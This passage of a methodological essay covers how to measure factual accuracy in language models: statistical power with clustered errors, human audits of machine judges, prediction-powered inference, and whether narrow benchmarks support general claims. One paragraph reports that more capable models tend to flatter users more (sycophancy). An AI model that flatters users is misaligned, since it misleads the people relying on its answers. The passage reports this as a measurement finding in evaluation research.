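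But errors cluster within biographies, as they do in HalluEntity. A σ of 25 points implies a correlation of about 0.24 between facts in the same biography. By the formula for overlapping evidence, 35 such facts carry as much information as

35 / (1 + 34 × 0.24) ≈ 3.8

independent ones. With 120 biographies per model, the chance of detecting a real 3-point difference is therefore about 15%, not 80%. A researcher who still treated the facts as independent would also find a "significant" difference between two equally good models about half the time.

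Mistakes of this size happen with real data. Miller found that the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once he allowed for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

By the same arithmetic, checking ten randomly chosen facts per biography instead of all 35 could save money, because it would require about 21% more biographies but 65% fewer facts in total. The saving is smaller when one page covers the whole biography, since the worker has to read that page anyway, and larger when each fact needs its own search.

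### Machine labels that people audit

In the cheapest design, a language model labels everything and people check a sample. *MUCH* (2025) reports that people labelled roughly 350 claims an hour, so labelling its full dataset by hand would have taken about 100 hours. Labelling it all by machine cost about $50.

The audit's conclusions depend on how researchers choose the sample. For PsiloQA, three people checked 100 randomly selected English answers. The words GPT-4o marked overlapped with theirs by 71.0%, compared with 76.8% between the people themselves. Those figures are fairly close, but the sample is small and provides no direct evidence about the dataset's other 13 languages.

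GPT-4o also wrote PsiloQA's questions and reference answers. If it misread a Wikipedia passage when writing a reference answer, it could later label a correct response as a hallucination. An auditor who trusted the reference answer would make the same mistake, but could catch it by rereading the passage.

Other projects send people only the difficult cases. In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), which concerns values in news stories rather than truthfulness, 32 students reviewed cases that the automatic stages had not confidently resolved. The students, some of them volunteers, worked for 455 hours. The project cost about $5,600, more than half of which went to language models.

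Having people check only the labels a judge model is unsure about is a good use of their time if the model's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy. Suppose the model labels 10,000 claims, 9,000 of them with high confidence, and 4% of those 9,000 labels are wrong. Even if people correct every error in the other 1,000, the dataset will still contain 360 undetected errors. A random check of 300 high-confidence labels would reveal the problem by turning up about 12 of these errors.

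A judge model is most likely to make confident mistakes when it and the tested model learned the same falsehood, perhaps from the same web page. The judge then marks the false answer as true, and no person reviews it. A second judge trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who need an accurate average, and not a correct label for every item, can combine a large machine-labelled sample with a small human-labelled one. Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it. As *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* sets it out, the estimate is

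θ̂ = (1/N) Σ J̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Jᵢ)

Here J̃ⱼ is the machine judge's score for each of N responses that no person has labelled. Hᵢ and Jᵢ are the human and machine judge scores for each of n responses that have both.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 biographies and estimates their average precision at 70%. People label another 100, chosen at random from the same set of prompts, and find an average of 58%, while the judge's average for those 100 is 66%. The judge overestimates precision by 8 points on the labelled biographies, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

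Combining human labels with a machine judge's scores reduces the margin of error. With a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 human labels alone give a 95% margin of about 4.9 points. If the differences between human and machine scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, adding the judge's scores brings the margin down to about 3.3 points. Without the judge, that margin would require about 217 human labels.

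A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related method to work out how many human labels a study still needs. Let n* be the number it would need without a judge, and ρ the correlation between the human scores and the scores predicted from the judge's. However many machine labels the researcher adds, the number of human labels can't fall below

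n*(1 − ρ²)

A study that would need 200 human labels without a machine judge needs at least 60 with one if ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 machine labels, 65 human labels are enough. If ρ² is only 0.1, the study needs at least 180 human labels, and the judge is hardly worth using. Estimating ρ² takes a pilot study, which also costs money.

In the earlier example of two models answering different prompts, a ρ² of 0.7 would cut the human-labelled responses needed per model from 1,090 to 327 at best. Researchers can't simply multiply this saving by the one from giving both models the same prompts, because the judge then has to predict which model did better on each prompt. A judge may easily detect that both biographies of an obscure botanist are poor but be unreliable at identifying the worse one.

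### What the correction assumes

The method requires people to label a random sample of the responses that the estimate is about. If they label only English answers, or only the ones that are easy to check, the correction applies only to those. The judge must also stay the same throughout the study, but it may change if a company updates the model. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of partial human auditing, lists representative sampling and stable verifier behaviour among its assumptions, and it tested its method only on multiple-choice questions with simulated audits.

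When these conditions hold, errors that the judge shares with the tested model do not bias the estimate, because people catch them in the random sample. These errors still make the judge less useful, so the researcher needs more human labels.

Reusing an old correction is riskier. Suppose people accept 85% of model A's claims and the judge accepts 90%, so the correction is −5 points. Model B comes from the same company as the judge and shares more of its mistakes. People would accept 80% of B's claims, but the judge accepts 92%. Applying A's correction gives B a score of 87%, so B wrongly appears better than A. Each new model therefore needs its own human labels, though fewer than before.

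No formula can correct an error that the human labels share with the judge's. When Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, their annotators saw the same search results that VeriScore had used. If a search missed the one page that confirmed a true claim, the annotators and VeriScore would both reject the claim, and comparing them would show no error. Giving annotators the judge's verdict before they decide creates a similar risk. Kim also warns that high agreement doesn't prove that a judge and a person are measuring the same thing. Independent evidence for at least part of the human sample would help, but it brings back the search costs that using the judge was supposed to avoid.

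### Costs other than money

Experts are scarce as well as expensive. Shaib and colleagues say that the cost of medical expertise limited the size of their study. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts assess models on decisions that executives face. It notes that as an organisation loses access to the original experts, it becomes harder to add newer models without repeating the whole study, because different experts would give different scores.

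Academics often do the labelling themselves, which can make it look free. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six PhD students and two master's students labelled papers alongside their normal work. At standard German research salaries, their time was worth about €6,300.

Publishing a dataset can also reduce its value. Once the questions and answers are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that such leakage inflates scores by rewarding memorisation. Keeping the data private prevents this but stops outsiders from finding wrong labels. Publishing only part of it, as with MASK, is a compromise, though the private part is then too small for some comparisons and outsiders cannot audit it.

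Labelling may also do little for a researcher's career, although good figures on this are hard to find. The 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed all appeared at leading conferences, so a new dataset can earn a publication. Researchers usually can't earn one by correcting 40 labels in an old dataset or paying for human scores on this year's models.

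## When can a narrow benchmark support a general claim?

Human labels can cost several dollars per response, so most researchers will keep using a few shared tests rather than collect new labels for every claim, and that is often the right choice.

### What shared tests are good for

Readers can't compare results when every team uses its own test. The five training methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt had no test set in common, and each used its own reward, the automatic score that training is meant to raise. When they scored every method's answers with every method's reward, the rewards gave conflicting results. FLAME's reward even gave the untrained model's answers a higher score than those of the model trained with FLAME. A reader of all five original papers could not have told which method was best, or whether "more factual" meant the same thing in any two of them.

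When many groups use the same test, it also becomes worth spending money on better tools for it. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check one response, which takes about 100 seconds. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained one model to do the whole job 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 when averaged by model and 0.80 for single responses. But the faster model learned from VeriScore's labels and will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the 0.94 correlation is not evidence that either scorer is right.

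Short, fixed answers are easy to check. Critics were able to find doubtful answers in TruthfulQA because anyone can read its 817 questions, which isn't possible with a private set of users' conversations.

A narrow test can refute a general claim, even though it can't establish one. FactGRPO's 18-point loss on TruthfulQA is enough to reject the claim that the method makes a model more truthful on every kind of question. An 18-point gain would have shown only that it helps with common misconceptions.

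Finally, a narrow test may put models in the right order even if its scores mean little elsewhere.

### Do rankings carry over?

The best evidence that rankings persist comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another popular image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. In both cases, a straight line predicted a classifier's new accuracy from its old one (in percent):

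ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

An ImageNet classifier that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and one that scored 70% would score about 58%. The gap between the two classifiers grows from 10 points to about 11.

Slopes above 1 are evidence against the idea that scores dropped because researchers had tuned classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. If that tuning explained the newer classifiers' high scores, they should have lost the most on fresh images, but they lost less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues think scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only their easiest new images.

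Rankings also held under larger changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet on which Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms. Each algorithm improved on the previous one by a similar amount to that on ImageNet. This supports claims about methods as well as finished models. The nearest equivalent in factuality research is Amatya and colleagues' rebuild, in which most of the published gains did not reappear, though some training runs were much shorter than the originals.

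Model rankings are probably less stable on factuality tests than on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers scored from 21% to 83% on the old test, and almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in the same order. The order changed more at the top, where the first-place classifier fell to third and the fourth-place one rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test. Someone choosing between the leading chatbots is comparing models that are similarly close.

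The classifiers had also all trained on the same images, whereas language model developers choose their own data, so one model's training may have included many questions of a type that was rare in another's. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics questions, and found that they were much more consistent when every model first trained on the task. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed even without this training. The ImageNet replications are more like the comparison with the variant. Equal training may show more fairly what models could do, but a company that buys a chatbot gets it without that training.

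In factuality research, model rankings agree fairly well between subjects but poorly between tasks. The correlation between people and computing in WildHallucinations is 0.79, while the correlation between recalling facts and staying faithful to a document in Google's FACTS suite is 0.28. Switching to a new set of biographies would therefore probably preserve most of a ranking, but switching from biographies to summaries might not.

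### Convergent and discriminant validity

Even a stable ranking doesn't show which property the tests measure. To find out, psychologists check whether tests meant to measure the same property correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). If scores on biographies correlate at 0.8 with scores on medical facts, but also at 0.8 with scores on programming, there is no reason to call what they share "truthfulness".

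Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the simplest mathematical version of this idea, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one model's scores on several tests, and f lists the model's levels of a smaller number of underlying properties, called factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is error that affects only one test, such as error from confusing wording. Researchers observe x for many models and estimate the rest. Two tests of truthfulness should both have high loadings on the same factor, and a programming test should have a much lower loading on that factor.

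General capability can produce the same correlations as a shared truthfulness factor. Suppose capability c and truthfulness t are unrelated, and all scores are on a standard scale. The correlation between tests a and b is then

r = L_ac L_bc + L_at L_bt

If both tests have loadings of 0.8 on capability and 0.3 on truthfulness, the correlation between them is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. If both have loadings of 0.854 on capability and none on truthfulness, it is also 0.73.

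Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of capability. With capability held constant, the correlation between the tests is 0.25 in the first case (0.09/0.36) and zero in the second. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 125 models, but Zhao and colleagues compared 15 and Song and colleagues compared 16.

### How much of a truthfulness score is capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on several safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a rank correlation of 0.81 with capability and 0.83 with the computing power used in training. For base models, the correlation with capability was 0.70.

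TruthfulQA looks like an ordinary capability test, because its correlation with the combined score from 12 capability tests is 0.81. The combined score captured 70.8% of the variation in those tests, so a typical one had a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. The paper instead compares TruthfulQA's 0.81 with 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests, which makes TruthfulQA look more closely tied to capability than an ordinary capability test. That comparison is unfair because a combination of 12 tests is less noisy than a single test, so it correlates better with anything related. With only 26 models, TruthfulQA's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the result may not apply to written answers.

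Whether a test tracks capability can depend on the formula used to score it. Ren and colleagues scored models' confidence in their answers in two ways. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A direct measure of calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.20.

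A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But in a simple right-or-wrong version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. A company could therefore release a model that is more accurate but no better calibrated, and present its better Brier score as progress on admitting uncertainty.

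*Safetywashing* counts its sycophancy test among those whose scores had a low correlation with capability, but the correlation was −0.67, which is as strong as one of 0.67. More capable models tended to flatter users more, so a sycophancy score is also hard to interpret without knowing how capable the model is.

Kearns applied factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions that mostly involve reasoning. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size could predict. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size, because it disappears when the factor model includes size explicitly.

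The published results don't quite support that argument. Kearns added size to the standard model and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and scores instead of a straight line. The S-shaped relation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, leaving three main factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding size barely changed these shares. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also suggests that models share more than size, perhaps including the quality of their training. The study's method could be applied to truthfulness, but its results don't settle the question because none of the 19 tasks was designed to test truthfulness.

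The research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch's description reverses those two numbers, probably by mistake. The correlation of 0.79 between the topics of people and computing in WildHallucinations is therefore about what two ordinary benchmarks in the same category would show. This comparison is rough because Epoch's correlations are often based on few models, and mixing old models with new ones raises them.

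Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for such correlations. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers pay to improve at the same time. Past scores would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are separate, accuracy in law and medicine could rise together for years and then diverge in new models when a company stops buying medical training data.

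Some measures do vary separately from capability. Jackson and colleagues define a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among its responses that are not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. In their 2025 results, larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. The rate depends heavily on how readily a model abstains, so it is better evidence of a habit separate from capability than of truthfulness as a whole.

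Other evaluations also find that different aspects of truthfulness are partly separate. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for government use in Dutch, found only a weak relation between factuality and honesty. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score. *KGHaluBench* (2026) splits hallucinations into two kinds. Failures to recognise the subject of a question fell from 55% in smaller models to 12% in large commercial ones, while errors of detail fell by only about 25%. A single hallucination rate would combine errors that fall quickly as models become more capable with errors that fall slowly.

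### One comparison across five domains

The number of domains also limits what a benchmark can support. In WildHallucinations, Claude 3 Haiku's score minus GPT-4o's was +6.23 points for people, −0.74 for culture, −1.23 for geography, −0.31 for computing and +0.78 for finance. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 3.05. If these five domains were a random sample of all domains, the 95% interval for the average difference would be

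0.95 ± 2.78 × 3.05/√5 = 0.95 ± 3.8

or about −2.8 to 4.7. (The usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78 because there are only five values.) In a typical domain, then, Haiku could be nearly 5 points better than GPT-4o or nearly 3 points worse.

More prompts within the same domains would hardly help. With D domains and m prompts in each, the variance of the mean is

τ²/D + σ²/(Dm)

where τ is how much the true difference varies between domains and σ is how much it varies between prompts in one domain. More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose σ is 20 points and each domain has 500 prompts. Chance then accounts for 0.8 of the observed variance of 9.3, and even unlimited prompts would narrow the interval only from ±3.8 to ±3.6. Twenty domains with the same spread would narrow it to ±1.4.

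For a claim about these five domains alone, the number of prompts does matter. On the same assumptions, the margin would be about ±0.8, so Haiku's average lead would be statistically significant. The lead would still be misleading, because Haiku declined to write about more than a quarter of the entities.

The five domains are not really a random sample. Zhao and colleagues sorted the entities into 20 categories but published separate scores only for those with more than 500 entities, which leaves out medicine, history and most of the sciences. The boundaries between categories are also somewhat arbitrary. If the list had split people into athletes, politicians and artists, each with the same 6.23-point lead, the mean would be 2.5 instead of 0.95. Without people, it would be −0.4. The formula for the interval is unreliable when one of the five values is extreme, so the interval is best read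 as a sign of how little five domains can show.

### Matching claims to evidence

Broader claims need more varied tests, and extra questions of the same kind can't make up for a lack of variety.

| Type of claim | Example | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | A beats B on NQ-Open | Same questions and settings, a margin of error, and a hand-checked sample of labels |
| One genre | A writes more accurate biographies than B | At least two sets of biographies with separate origins, with abstentions and length reported |
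| A ranking | A is more accurate than B across subjects | The same models in at least six domains, with each domain held out in turn |
| A method's effect | Method M reduces hallucinations | The same base models with and without M, several training runs, whole domains kept out of training and tuning, and an independent rebuild |
| Truthfulness in general | A is more truthful than B | Domains sampled from a stated range of uses, several kinds of task, a separate honesty test, and a control for capability |

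Holding out each domain in turn tests whether the average over the other four predicts its winner. For Haiku and GPT-4o, the prediction is right for only one of the five domains, finance. For GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, it is right for all five, because GPT-4o leads in every domain, by 8 to 29 points. A general claim about which model ranks higher is therefore much safer for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B than for Haiku and GPT-4o.

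The minimum is six domains because five are too few to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. If two models were equally good and each domain were a coin toss, one of them would lead in all five domains 1 time in 16, but in all six only 1 time in 32. If the winner loses one domain, the test needs at least nine in total.

To support a general claim about a training method, researchers need to test it on a domain they kept out of every earlier stage, including the choice of settings. If a model was trained on biographies, testing it on legal questions could show whether it has learned anything that applies beyond biographies, which holding out a random fifth of the biographies can't show.

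Datasets have separate origins if different people chose the prompts, the facts come from different sources and the labels don't depend on the same judge. Two sets of biographies checked against Wikipedia by the same language model don't have separate origins, even if they cover different people. Complete separation is rarely possible, so a paper should list what its datasets share.

The easiest way to control for capability is to compare versions of one base model that differ only in their later training. Models from different companies differ in too many other ways, so researchers who compare them have to choose models with similar capability scores, or use enough models to estimate the effect of capability and subtract it.
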